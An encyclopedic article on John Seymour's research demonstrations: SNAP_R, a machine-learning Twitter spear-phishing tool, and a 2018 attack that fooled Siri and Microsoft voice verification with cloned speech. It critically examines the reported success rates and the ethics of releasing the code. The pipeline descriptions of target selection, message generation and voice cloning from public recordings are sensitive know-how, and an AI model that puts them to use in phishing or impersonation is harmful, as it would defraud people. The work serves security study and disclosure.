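# John Seymour's demonstrations of machine-learning spear phishing and voice cloning

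## John Seymour and the design of SNAP_R

John Seymour is a security data scientist who twice showed in public that machine learning could automate social engineering, which means tricking people or identity checks into giving access. In August 2016, while working at ZeroFOX, a social media security company in Baltimore, he and his colleague Philip Tully presented SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance), a program that selected Twitter users and wrote each one a tweet with a link. Two years later, while at the software company Salesforce, he and the engineer Azeem Aqil showed that cloned speech could fool voice-based login.

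### Seymour and Tully

Building attacks was the smaller part of Seymour's work. According to his biography for the voice talk, *Your Voice is My Passport* (Seymour and Aqil, 2018), he analysed log data by day, wrote a dissertation on malware datasets by night and experimented with offensive machine learning in his free time.

Seymour entered the field through malware research. He finished a master's thesis on quantum computation for malware analysis in 2014, then worked at CyberPoint International, another Baltimore company, while studying for a doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). In a conference talk from that period, *"Quantum" Classification of Malware*, he showed that a 512-qubit D-Wave machine could run a minimal malware classifier about as accurate as the standard ones, though with a surprising amount of overhead.

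Seymour's doctoral research was about flawed malware datasets. A program that learns to recognise malware depends on the samples it learns from, and Seymour thought researchers were careless about them. Several of his biographies include the aside "seriously, do people still use malware datasets from 1998?" A classifier also needs harmless files for contrast, and *Building a Benign Data Set* (Brandon and Seymour, 2017) proposed a standard for collecting them. For his dissertation, *Detecting, Quantifying, and Mitigating Bias in Malware Datasets* (2020), Seymour labelled more than 33 million malware samples and found that the models from several earlier studies were highly sensitive to drift, meaning change in the data over time.

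By August 2018 he had moved to Salesforce. The BSidesLV speaker page *John Seymour* listed him in 2019 as a member of the company's Detection and Response team, which gathers security logs and turns them into alerts. He spoke at that Las Vegas conference about alerts that waste an analyst's time. Seymour's *Reducing Inactionable Alerts via Policy Layer* (2019) proposed stacking a second model on the detection models to estimate whether anyone could act on a given alert. Salesforce applied for a patent on much the same idea in December 2019. In *Actionability Determination for Suspicious Network Events* (2021), Seymour, Malkapuram and Agrawal describe multiplying an event's suspicion score by $\lambda^{\alpha}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is the number of tests the event fails, such as a check for a host name. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an event that fails three tests keeps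 an eighth of its score.

The inventor is very probably the same man, since the employer and subject match, although the names differ slightly. Patent Leaderboard, on its page *Anuj Gargeya Malkapuram*, lists a "John C. Seymour" on the granted patent, while the dissertation is by John Jefferson Seymour III. The dissertation, dated January 2020, is his last dated work, and no later job or conference talk has been found.

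Tully came to security from computational neuroscience. The biographies for *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* (2016), his talk with Seymour at the hacker conference DEF CON, describe him as a senior data scientist at ZeroFOX who was about to defend a joint doctorate at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the University of Edinburgh. His earlier research was on large models of neural circuits and how they learn patterns of spikes, so he had long experience with neural networks but very little with hacking. He and Seymour published SNAP_R as joint work and did not specify who contributed what.

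### The trade-off

Phishing means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or handing over secrets by posing as someone they trust. In most phishing, the attacker sends the same message to a vast number of people. Nearly all of them ignore it, but the few who fall for it make the attack worthwhile. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one person and tailors the message to them. This makes the message far more convincing, but someone has to do the research and writing for every target.

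The Social-Engineer Toolkit, a free program that security testers use, could already produce the web page or infected document that a phishing link led to, but its users still had to write the message that got the victim to click. In their white paper *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully set out to automate the writing as well, aiming to combine the reach of bulk phishing with the success rate of tailored phishing.

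In the slides for the talk, also titled *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, Seymour and Tully charted the trade-off between effort and success. They placed bulk phishing at low effort and 5–14% success, manual spear phishing at high effort and 45%, and SNAP_R at almost no effort and above 30%. The chart is probably right that manual spear phishing succeeds more often than bulk phishing, but the 45% is doubtful. In the white paper, they took it from a 2014 study of hijacked accounts by Elie Bursztein and colleagues, which used Google's data. In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018), they dropped the 45% and cited the same study for a different figure, that 13.78% of users enter their credentials on a phishing site. Large language models have since removed much of the extra effort of tailoring messages. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing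 using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues put the cost of tailoring at about three cents an email.

### Honey-Phish and the choice of Twitter

The nearest precedent was Honey-Phish, which Robbie Gallagher presented at the ShmooCon security conference in 2016. His program answered phishers' emails with machine-written text and tried to get them to click a link, so that he could find out where they were. Gallagher had no collection of phishing emails to train on, so he used posts from Reddit's personal finance forum, reasoning that scammers are interested in money. According to Seymour and Tully, the English was noticeably off and only 2 phishers responded to 41 emails.

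They blamed the prose and may well be right, but 41 emails are too few to be sure. The recipients were professional fraudsters, presumably more wary than most people. Also, 2 in 41 is about 5%, the bottom of the range that Seymour and Tully quote for bulk phishing of the general public.

Seymour and Tully took their text generator, a Markov model (explained below), from Honey-Phish, which also convinced them that the generator needed a more forgiving medium than email. Broken English makes a phishing email easy to spot. On Twitter, which then capped posts at 140 characters, people already wrote in the clipped, ungrammatical style that their white paper calls "Twitterese". A generator also has fewer chances to make mistakes when it only has to produce a dozen words or so. On one of their closing slides, they cheerfully conceded that the machine's grammar was bad and that Twitter users did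 not care.

Twitter's API, the interface through which programs read and post, also made bots easy to run. Users routinely shortened links to save characters, and a shortened link hides its destination. They also publicly shared their jobs, interests and daily habits, so a program could do the background reading that takes a human spear phisher so much time.

### From username to tweet

Suppose an operator gives SNAP_R a list of usernames, and one of them belongs to the head of a small firm who has tweeted for years, mostly about cycling and mostly after ten at night.

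SNAP_R first selects its targets. It writes only to users who look either easy to fool or especially valuable, because Twitter would soon have closed an account that wrote to everybody for breaking its terms of service. The program turns each profile into a set of features, such as follower counts, the number of posts, the age of the account, the words in the self-description, and whether the user has changed the default settings. It then groups similar profiles with the k-means algorithm, which places $k$ centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Seymour and Tully used three clusters. They had also tried four other clustering methods, with a random search over the settings of each.

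To compare the candidates they used the silhouette score. For one user, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of the same cluster and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The user's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all users. It runs from −1 (everyone is in the wrong group) to 1 (tight groups, far apart). Theirs came to 0.71, a little above the band of 0.5 to 0.7 that they labelled "reasonable structure" in the slides. A user with exactly that score sits about three and a half times closer to the members of their own cluster than to those of the next one.

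Seymour and Tully targeted a cluster of people with many followers and posts, old accounts, customised settings, and self-descriptions that mentioned company names or titles such as "CEO". Their slide about high-value users gave Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as the example. The cyclist also falls into this group. But a silhouette score measures only how distinct the groups are, not whether people in one click more readily than people in another. Seymour and Tully write that they identified the promising cluster empirically, but they did not publish click rates for each cluster.

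After accepting a target, SNAP_R downloads some of the person's past tweets. The operator can set how far back it reads; reading more tweets is slower but more accurate. SNAP_R counts the words, discards filler such as prepositions, and uses the most frequent remaining word as the topic, which for the cyclist is "cycling". Seymour and Tully tried more elaborate ways of finding a topic and found them no better. SNAP_R also sorts these tweets by hour of the day, finds the busiest hour, and schedules its own post for a random minute within it. The cyclist would get a message some time after ten in the evening, when they are likely to be looking at Twitter.

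Next, one of two generators writes the text. SNAP_R puts the target's username at the start and a link at the end. On Twitter, starting with the username made the post a reply that hardly anyone else would see. In the experiments, the link went through Google's shortening service to Google's home page, so a click did no harm. Each target had a separate link so the researchers could tell who had clicked. The white paper also describes a variant in which the tweet had a question from a DEF CON social engineering contest instead of a link, and an answer stood in for leaked information. The 2018 paper covers only the version with links.

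SNAP_R tailored its messages very little, using only the target's name, a favourite word and the hour when the target was usually active. Seymour and Tully also considered using the target's opinions on a topic, locations from tagged photographs, and events the person planned to attend, but they list these only as ideas. The program did not pose as anyone the target knew. The sender was a stranger whose account the researchers had given a believable profile and some ordinary posts, and part of the trust came from the familiar Google address in the link. A skilled human spear phisher does much more than this, but SNAP_R was designed on the assumption that less would be enough on Twitter.

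### Two text generators

A Markov model picks each next word according to how often words followed one another in its training text. Take a training text of just two invented posts, "the keys on the table are mine" and "the lamp on the table is new". Counting the pairs gives the whole model:

| Current word | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| the | table 0.5, keys 0.25, lamp 0.25 |
| keys | on 1 |
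| lamp | on 1 |
| on | the 1 |
| table | are 0.5, is 0.5 |
| are | mine 1 |
| is | new 1 |

Starting from "the", the chance of getting the first post back is the product of the steps:

$$0.25 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.0625$$

The chance of "the keys on the table is new" is also 0.0625. By the time the model reaches "table" it has no record of whether the sentence began with keys or a lamp, so it gets the verb wrong half the time. It can also produce "the keys on the lamp on the table is new", with a probability of about 1.6%. Every pair of neighbouring words is fine and the sentence is nonsense. (In the 2018 paper Seymour and Tully call this generator a "Hidden Markov Model", which is normally the name of a different and more complicated thing. Their 2016 descriptions, based on the frequencies of word pairs, fit the plain kind.)

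A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that keeps earlier words in memory when predicting the next one. At each word $t$ it updates a list of numbers $c_t$, its memory:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is new material computed from the current word and the network's previous output, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The "gates" $f_t$ and $i_t$ have values between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new material to add. In an idealised case, "keys" would write something like "plural" into one entry, a gate value near 1 would preserve it through "on the table", and the network would then give "are" a higher probability. The network learns to do this during training by adjusting its internal weights until its predictions fit the text. Real networks spread such information over many entries in ways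 that are hard to interpret.

SNAP_R built a new Markov model for each target from that person's recent tweets, but it trained the LSTM only once, for all targets, and then gave it each target's topic word to start from. There was no standard collection of phishing messages or phishing tweets to learn from, so Seymour and Tully assembled their own training data from spear phishing examples, some of them from penetration tests (attacks that an organisation commissions against itself), along with Reddit posts and a large number of ordinary tweets. They also used ready-made GloVe vectors derived from Twitter, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses are close together.

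### Cost and weak points

According to the slides, Seymour and Tully trained a three-layer network, with about 500 units per layer, on more than two million tweets. Training took 5.5 days on a machine rented from Amazon at 65 cents an hour, for a total of $85.80. Because the same network served every target, the training cost spread over a thousand people was under nine cents per target, and it fell further with each additional one. The total excludes the researchers' own time and any failed runs, but a hobbyist could have afforded the computing.

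The slides list the faults of both generators. The LSTM took days and a lot of data to train, used more space, and needed retraining for every new language. But it modeled language in more depth, and the same model worked across users. Seymour and Tully rated its accuracy "high" and the Markov model's "medium", without saying how they had measured either.

The Markov model trained in seconds, but on very little text. If someone has posted only a few dozen tweets, most words in them are followed by only one other word, so the model mostly repeats the person's own sentences. This overfitting made the Markov option weakest on users who seldom posted. The model also produced out-of-date tweets, about a match or a holiday that the target had mentioned months before. Its one clear advantage was that it needed no adaptation to other languages. A model trained on a Portuguese speaker's tweets writes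 Portuguese, and for this reason Seymour and Tully claimed in the white paper that their method worked across languages "out-of-the-box". According to their own slides, this was true only of the Markov model, the cruder of the two generators.

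## What the Twitter tests showed and how SNAP_R was received

Seymour and Tully tested SNAP_R on real Twitter users twice. In a pilot, they sent 90 people a harmless link and counted the clicks. They also ran a two-hour contest between the program and a journalist.

### The pilot

SNAP_R sent one scheduled post to each of the 90 targets, all of whom had used the hashtag #cat. In their slides, Seymour and Tully report that 17% of the targets, or about 15 people, had clicked the link after two hours. After two days, the share was somewhere between 30% and 66%.

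The range is so wide because Seymour and Tully could not tell which visitors were human. Google's shortening service logged visits to all 90 links, but some of the visitors were probably crawlers, programs that follow links automatically, for instance to check them against a list of malicious sites. In their 2018 paper, they explain how they tried to filter these out. For 27 links (30%), the visitors came through t.co, Twitter's own link service, and they took these visitors to be people using Twitter's web application. Another 36% of the links had visits from countries through which they thought crawlers were unlikely to route traffic. They left out the remaining third.

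The 66% figure therefore depends on a judgement about where crawlers operate, and the researchers published no list of countries to check it against. The 30% figure is much firmer. Simonite (2016) reported in *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You'll Never Know Are Spam* that some people wrote back to say the link was broken and ask for it again, so some of the clicks were certainly human.

Ninety people is still a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 90 runs from about 22% to 40%, and it accounts only for random variation. People who post about cats may also click more readily than the executives whom Seymour and Tully considered the most valuable targets.

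### The contest

According to Gizmodo's 2017 article *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist was Thomas Fox-Brewster, a staff writer at Forbes. He and SNAP_R each had two hours to phish as many Twitter users as they could, and Seymour and Tully again waited two days before counting clicks. They switched off SNAP_R's scheduling because waiting for each target's busiest hour would have kept them from measuring how fast it worked.

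The 2016 slides and the 2018 paper give different counts of Fox-Brewster's targets. The last row below is derived from the others.

| | Fox-Brewster, 2016 slides | Fox-Brewster, 2018 paper | SNAP_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | about 200 | 129 | 819 |
| Posts per minute | 1.67 | 1.075 | 6.85 |
| Clicks | 49 | 49 | 275 |
| Clicks per target | 25% | 38% | 34% |

Each version of his score is internally consistent (200 posts in 120 minutes is 1.67 a minute, and 129 is 1.075), so a single typing error does not explain the change, and neither do Seymour and Tully. If he wrote to 200 people, SNAP_R had the better click rate, by a margin that chance would not easily produce. If he wrote to 129, his rate was slightly better than SNAP_R's, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The 129 figure is probably right, because it is an exact count, was given later, and is less favorable to the tool.

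SNAP_R's clear advantage was volume. With the 2018 count, its lead in clicks breaks down like this:

$$\frac{275}{49} = \frac{819}{129} \times \frac{275/819}{49/129} \approx 6.35 \times 0.88 \approx 5.6$$

SNAP_R sent more than six times as many posts, and each was a little less likely to get a click. Even with the count of 200, its lead in clicks came more from sending 4.1 times as many posts than from a click rate 1.4 times as high.

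Gizmodo nevertheless credited the program with "a substantially better conversion rate", although by its own figures SNAP_R had the lower rate, with 275 victims out of just over 800 targets against Fox-Brewster's 49 out of 129. Seymour and Tully also overstate the result in their abstract when they claim to "outperform humans manually performing the same task". They tested SNAP_R against one person, a journalist rather than a professional phisher, and it beat him only on quantity.

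The tasks also differed, because Fox-Brewster was doing bulk phishing by hand. According to the slides, he copied and pasted messages to different hashtags. Computerworld reported that one spear phishing email takes five to ten minutes to write, so a person tailoring every message would finish between 12 and 24 in two hours, while Fox-Brewster sent at least 129.

This makes his messages the closest thing to a control group in either test. Seymour and Tully did not send a generic message with the same kind of link to similar people, so they could not measure how much the tailoring helped. By the 2018 count, Fox-Brewster's pasted messages did about as well per person as SNAP_R's tailored ones. The comparison is loose because he chose his own audience and presumably wrote better English than the program did, but it suggests that much of SNAP_R's success came from Twitter itself, where a short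 message from a stranger was normal.

The figure of 275 may also be too high. The row in the 2018 paper is labelled "Maximum Click-throughs", which suggests that Seymour and Tully included doubtful visits, as they had in the pilot's 66%. If so, the click rate fell from 66% in the pilot to 34% in the contest, counted the same way. They write that removing the scheduling "drastically reduces" the click rate. Timing may well matter that much, but the audience may also have changed. Simonite describes an experiment on people using the hashtag #Pokemon, about a third of whom clicked, and this sounds more like the contest than the pilot, which used #cat.

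In the slides, they called the program "arbitrarily scalable" with the number of machines. By 2018 they had identified Twitter's limits on automated posting as the largest bottleneck. An attacker would have needed more accounts with believable histories, as well as more computers.

### The 45% and the 14%

The 45% that Seymour and Tully quote for manual spear phishing is the form-completion rate of the most successful phishing page in a Google study, not a success rate for spear phishing. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) took 100 phishing pages that criminals had made with Google Forms and divided the number of completed forms by the number of page views. The rate averaged 13.7% and ranged from 3% to 45%.

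The 45% is the share of visitors to the most successful of 100 sampled phishing pages who typed in their details, whereas SNAP_R's figure is the share of people who clicked on a link. The word "manual" probably caused the confusion. Bursztein and colleagues use it for criminals who go through a stolen account by hand, and they treat targeted attacks as a separate category. They also warn that Google Forms may not be typical of phishing pages. In their sample, more than 99% of the stolen email addresses ended in .edu.

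The two measures describe successive steps of an attack. If 1,000 people receive a phishing message, 10% click, and 13.7% of those enter a password, the attacker gets about 14 passwords. At SNAP_R's 30% click rate, the same page would yield about 41. This assumes that SNAP_R's targets would have behaved like visitors to the Google Forms pages, which nobody tested.

The 5–14% range for bulk phishing is a better baseline. For the 2018 version, Seymour and Tully drew on an early study in which 7–11% of users clicked on a malicious link, and on a 2017 report by the telecoms company Verizon in which 7.3% of users fell for a phishing email. They also included Google's 13.78%, which makes the top of the range less reliable because it again counts completed forms. Without that figure, SNAP_R's 30% is roughly three or four times the usual rate, which is consistent with their claim to have tripled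 the success of earlier email campaigns. But the comparison is between Twitter users and email users, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from machine learning.

They had also planned a stronger test, whether people would answer questions from the DEF CON contest, but they give no results for it in the white paper, the slides or the 2018 paper. Answering a stranger's question takes more trust than clicking a link, so even a low response rate would have been informative.

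The tests' one real strength was that they recorded what people actually did. By contrast, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) describes a pilot in which 25 targets read printed messages in an interview and said whether they would click. That design allowed informed consent, but stated intentions are a poor substitute for clicks. Seymour and Tully recorded clicks from people who did not know they were in an experiment. The link was harmless, but neither of their papers mentions consent or an ethics review.

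### The press and the warning

Many headlines used the upper figure. Engadget's *Researcher-created Twitter bot phishes two out of three users* (2016) called the result "unbelievable", and there was some reason to doubt it. The Register's *Hackers unleash smart Twitter phishing tool that snags two in three users* further down misprinted the range as 30 to 60 percent. Mott's *How Hackers Use A.I. to Trick You Into Clicking Sketchy Links* gave the full range.

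Reports based on the talk or on interviews were more restrained. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise* gave 30% to 35%, and Computerworld gave about 33%. Seymour told Computerworld that the method was "slightly less effective" than manual spear phishing but "dramatically more efficient". The claim about efficiency is well supported, but the one about effectiveness relies on the mistaken 45% figure.

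On a slide near the end of the talk, Seymour and Tully warned that machine learning was rapidly becoming automated, "so black hats would have this capability soon" (black hats are criminal hackers), but they gave no date. They advised people not to click on links from strangers and to report suspicious accounts, and pointed out that the tool did not work at all against protected accounts, whose tweets only approved followers can read. They also wondered whether link-shortening services should take responsibility for malware.

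Mike Murray, head of security research at the mobile security company Lookout, told Simonite that the idea was "scary" but that real attacks were some time away. He said machine learning still required specialists and machines wrote badly. Google's Inbox app could suggest only one-sentence replies to an email, and if Google, the leader in the field, could do no better, Murray doubted that he could generate a really good phishing email.

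Tully agreed that widespread criminal use was not imminent, but said that the algorithms were getting easier to use and that nobody on Twitter expected perfect English. Murray was right about email in 2016, and Honey-Phish's poor results fit his view. But Tully had a point too, because SNAP_R needed only one short sentence, which was about what Google's app could already produce.

Others expected attacks sooner. When Information Security Buzz asked Mark James of the antivirus company ESET whether the technique would appear in the wild any time soon, he replied "Yes definitely". A year later, the security company Cylance polled attendees at the Black Hat conference, and 62% expected criminals to use AI for attacks within twelve months. Brian Wallace of Cylance told Gizmodo that hackers had been using AI for quite some time, but the article contains no documented case.

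In the same article, Staffan Truvé, chief technology officer of the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, disagreed. He did not think AI was a standard tool for criminals yet, because "the traditional methods still work" and switching would take time and money. His objection is better than Murray's because it does not depend on how well machines write. Bulk phishing was already profitable, and although SNAP_R was cheap to run, a criminal would still have had to build it or get it working, and then keep replacing suspended accounts.

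Truvé's argument applies less well to attackers who target particular people. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, point to Russian hackers who sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. This probably took a lot of work, and automation could have extended the attack further. They cite SNAP_R among several "impressive and troubling proofs of concept" and, as Seymour and Tully had argued, expect AI to weaken the trade-off between an attack's scale and its effectiveness. As of February 2018, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they add that such attacks would be hard to recognise because a phishing email does not show whether a person or a program wrote it.

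### Publishing the code

Seymour and Tully released the program and their findings. They told Computerworld that they had included a deliberate defect to limit malicious use, and that they could remove it for security researchers whose credentials they had verified. ZeroFOX still hosts the code on its public GitHub page, where it describes SNAP_R as a "pen-testing tool". Since the code is open, a competent programmer could look for the defect and repair it, so the precaution would mainly have stopped people without programming skills.

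Security researchers had been arguing about such releases for decades. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) contrasts full disclosure (publishing a tool or flaw to force defenders to act) with responsible disclosure (warning the affected party privately and publishing after it has had time to fix the problem). SNAP_R does not fit the second model very well because, as Tully put it in The Cipher Brief's *The Cybersecurity Fight*, "it's the humans on Twitter who are vulnerable." Twitter could have limited bots more strictly, but it had no faulty code to correct.

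Supporters of publication argue that defenders need to see an attack to prepare for it, and that attackers can build their own tools anyway. A company could use SNAP_R to find out how many of its employees would click on a phishing link. Evan Blair, ZeroFOX's chief business officer, told The Cipher Brief that offensive research also supplied data for training defensive systems. *Cybench* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, defends releasing attack software on similar grounds. It notes that testers widely use Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into computers, and argues that the toolkit's benefits "vastly outweigh the risks" even though criminals can use it too. SNAP_R took two doctoral students about two months to make, according to Computerworld, so withholding it would not have held back a capable criminal group for long.

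ZeroFOX also stood to gain commercially from publishing an alarming number, though this does not make the results wrong. It sold protection against attacks on social media, and the day before the Black Hat talk ZeroFOX (2016) announced a new research team with SNAP_R as its debut.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make the best case against publication. They agree that disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because a repair is often quick to write, fixes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. But they argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion without checking that the same conditions hold. Where no easy and effective defence exists, publication may help attackers more than defenders. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use a published method but not to invent it.

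By this standard, SNAP_R is a mixed case. A software update can't stop people from clicking on links, but Twitter could close accounts and restrict automated posting across the whole platform. Shevlane and Dafoe also distinguish between publishing results, code and easy-to-use tools, and the decision to release the code looks like the weakest part. The click rates and a general description would have been enough to warn the public. The code also helped people run their own tests, with or without permission.

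OpenAI was more cautious in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could produce plausible text in bulk. It withheld the larger versions at first and described its staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, where Seymour was then working, also argued for openness, drawing an analogy with security research.

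SNAP_R seems to have caused no comparable dispute, at its release or later. Even in computer security, withholding code can be more controversial than publishing it. In 2021 GitHub removed a working demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's email server software. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how the removal angered security researchers, some of whom suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner, Microsoft.

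At least one outside researcher built on the released tool. *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter* (2018) adapted SNAP_R's method to study whether supporters of different US parties would click on links from a fake news outlet before the midterm elections. Some later researchers on AI phishing have been more guarded about their methods. *Exploring the Dark Side of AI* (2023), a study of phishing attacks made with ChatGPT, omits the prompts and details of how the researchers built the attacks.

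## The 2018 voice-cloning attack on voice login

Two years after SNAP_R, which targeted people, Seymour demonstrated an attack on software that verifies identity. He and Azeem Aqil presented it in a talk, "Your Voice is My Passport", at Black Hat on 9 August 2018 and at DEF CON the next day. Aqil, a former academic researcher, was a security engineer who helped build Salesforce's systems for detecting and handling attacks.

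Seymour and Aqil wanted to impersonate one chosen person to a service already in use, with little effort, which they took to mean an ordinary server, days or weeks of work, and no doctorate in data science. The speech could be "complete and utter garbage" to a human ear as long as the service accepted it.

The title comes from *Sneakers*, a 1992 film in which the heroes get past a voice-controlled lock by luring an employee into saying the words of his passphrase and playing back the recording. Seymour thought this would rarely work. Executives and politicians, the people most worth impersonating, seldom chat with strangers, and most people would be suspicious if asked to say "Hey Siri" into a microphone. A service can also change its passphrase, which makes an old recording useless. Text-to-speech software, which turns written text into speech, avoids these problems if it can speak in the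 target's voice, because the attacker can type whatever phrase the service expects.

### Recognition and authentication

Speaker recognition software judges whether a voice sounds like a known speaker. Speaker authentication grants access to an account or device based on a voice. Seymour and Aqil's argument depends on this distinction. Recognition can be useful even when it makes mistakes, but a mistake in authentication can let a stranger into someone's account.

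Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, uses recognition. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* explains the method. The owner says five phrases during set-up, and the phone turns each into a list of numbers, a speaker vector, meant to capture the voice and ignore the words and the background noise. When somebody later says "Hey Siri", the phone computes a new vector $x$ and compares it with the stored vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

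$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x\cdot v_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert} > \lambda$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the average exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, the phone wakes up. The calculation does not check whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker.

Apple added the check so that phones would stop waking up for other people. In its tests, the best version accepted 3.2% of other speakers' attempts and rejected 5.2% of the owner's. Raising the threshold lowers one of these rates and increases the other. Accepting 3.2% of strangers' attempts is tolerable for an assistant that reports the weather, but too risky for access to a bank account.

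Seymour and Aqil noted that neither Apple nor Google described its feature as authentication. The financial firm Charles Schwab did let customers authenticate by voice, by saying "my voice is my password" to access their accounts. Microsoft sold the same kind of check as a component for other companies' software. According to Microsoft's *Using speech in your UWP apps* (2016), a user recorded a phrase at least three times, and the service then returned a verdict and a confidence level for each later attempt.

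### The Lyrebird test

For their first test, Seymour and Aqil used Lyrebird, a commercial service founded by text-to-speech researchers. Anyone could open an account, read out 30 set sentences, and type a new sentence for the service to speak in their voice. A year earlier, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) had discussed Lyrebird in *Forging Voice* and warned that people were not ready for forged voices, since "we use people's voices to authenticate them all the time".

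Seymour and Aqil enrolled their own voices with Siri and with a public test version of Microsoft's service, then played both services passphrases generated by Lyrebird. Both accepted the cloned speech. In the recording shown at DEF CON, Seymour enrolled with the phrase "My voice is stronger than passwords". Microsoft's service accepted him when he repeated it and rejected him when he said a different sentence. The talk's automatic transcript is garbled at the next step, but the service also seems to have rejected Aqil when he said the correct phrase. It then accepted the Lyrebird version.

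The rejections indicate that the service was checking both the words and the voice. A useful comparison with a computer voice that resembled nobody in particular is missing. If the service had accepted that voice too, the success would have been partly due to synthetic speech in general, not only to the copy of Seymour's voice.

Lyrebird worked "very well" for Seymour but failed for Aqil, and they said it had trouble with many accents. One success in two voices is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, so the test showed only that the attack was possible. Seymour and Aqil also did not report how many attempts they made. That number matters because a clone that works one time in five is much more dangerous to a service that allows unlimited tries than to one that locks the account after two.

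Seymour and Aqil did not try the attack on Schwab or any other bank, but in the abstract for the talk they claimed that "standard speaker recognition and voice authentication systems are indeed fooled". One of the two systems they tested was a wake-up feature, and the other was still in beta. A bank might have set a stricter threshold or added other checks.

The basic idea was not new either. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham had already attacked voice verification with an off-the-shelf voice-morphing tool, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, and found that it could fool both software and human listeners.

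Lyrebird also had the problem shown in *Sneakers*, because the attacker had to get the target to say specific words. An attacker who could get someone to read out 30 set sentences could just as easily get them to read out the passphrase. However, Seymour and Aqil pointed out that Lyrebird's own database, or any company's store of customer voices, might be worth stealing for this reason.

### Cloning from public recordings

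To show how a real attack might work without the target's cooperation, they cloned Seymour's voice from his talks on YouTube.

A text-to-speech model learns from recordings paired with transcripts. In the type they used, one network predicts a spectrogram from the text, and a further step turns the spectrogram into audio. A spectrogram is a chart of how strong the sound is at each frequency over time. Training adjusts the network until its spectrograms resemble those of the recordings. The model can then generate speech for sentences that were not in the training data.

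The obstacle was the amount of speech needed, which Seymour and Aqil said was usually about 24 hours of good recordings from one person. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, trained Google's Tacotron 2 system on 24.6 hours from a single professional speaker. Listeners rated the results 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.58 for real recordings. The 24.6 hours produced a near-human voice but was not a measured minimum, and someone who only has to satisfy a login can probably manage with less.

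Seymour's talks yielded much less than that. After the pair threw out passages with applause or too many "ums", they had five to ten minutes of usable audio. Automatic transcription worked poorly because of the noise and pauses, so they transcribed the audio by hand, which took about an hour.

They first stretched this material by slowing it down and speeding it up, which also lowers and raises the pitch. To find out how far they could go, they altered a recording of Seymour saying "Hey Siri" and played it to his phone. Siri still recognised him at 0.88 times the normal speed and at 1.21 times, which is about two semitones down and three up. Making copies at speeds within this range multiplied the audio by about thirty:

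$$5 \text{ min} \times 30 = 2.5 \text{ hours} \qquad 10 \text{ min} \times 30 = 5 \text{ hours}$$

Five hours was still far short of 24, and the copies were less useful than new recordings. Thirty speeds spread evenly over the range are only about 1% apart, and every copy contains the same words. Any sound missing from the original ten minutes is missing from all five hours. Seymour and Aqil warned of overfitting for this reason. SNAP_R's Markov model had the same weakness with people who rarely tweeted.

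Seymour and Aqil made up for the shortage of recordings with transfer learning, which means training a model on plentiful general data first, then on a small amount of specific data. They trained their model on a large public collection of another person's speech until it spoke tolerably well, then continued training on Seymour's recordings. The model could already turn English spelling into speech, so the few minutes of his speech only had to change how the voice sounded. Seymour and Aqil suspected that the network's lower layers handled the basics of language and its higher layers handled pitch and accent, but they did not test this.

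At DEF CON they played the same film line before and after the switch. The first version sounded like the speaker in the public collection. The second sounded much more like Seymour, although Tom's Guide's *Your Voice Is No Longer Your Own* still described it as "a bit robotic". The general training had taken about two days and the adaptation one night. In other runs, a single pass through the target's recordings was sometimes enough, but sometimes the training went on for days. The whole project took about a month.

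Seymour and Aqil said that these clones were good enough to start getting past the services, but less consistently than Lyrebird's. This version of the attack is the most threatening because it doesn't need the victim's cooperation, but it also has the weakest evidence. Seymour and Aqil gave no success rate and used only Seymour's voice. At DEF CON they played the cloned speech but did not show a service accepting it.

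Seymour and Aqil also did not test whether a beginner could carry out the attack. Seymour used machine learning every day in his job, so the month they spent on it is a poor guide to how long a beginner would need. Free software had removed much of the difficulty, but someone still had to choose and prepare the recordings and judge when the training had worked.

In the talk, the researchers said they took the audio from YouTube and transcribed it by hand, and they repeated both points when they summed up the steps. Tom's Guide instead reported that they "decided not to transcribe any audio" and that Seymour read out prepared text, which would mean the attack needed a cooperative target. The reporter may have confused the attack with the Lyrebird test, in which Seymour did read set sentences.

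### The warning and the advice

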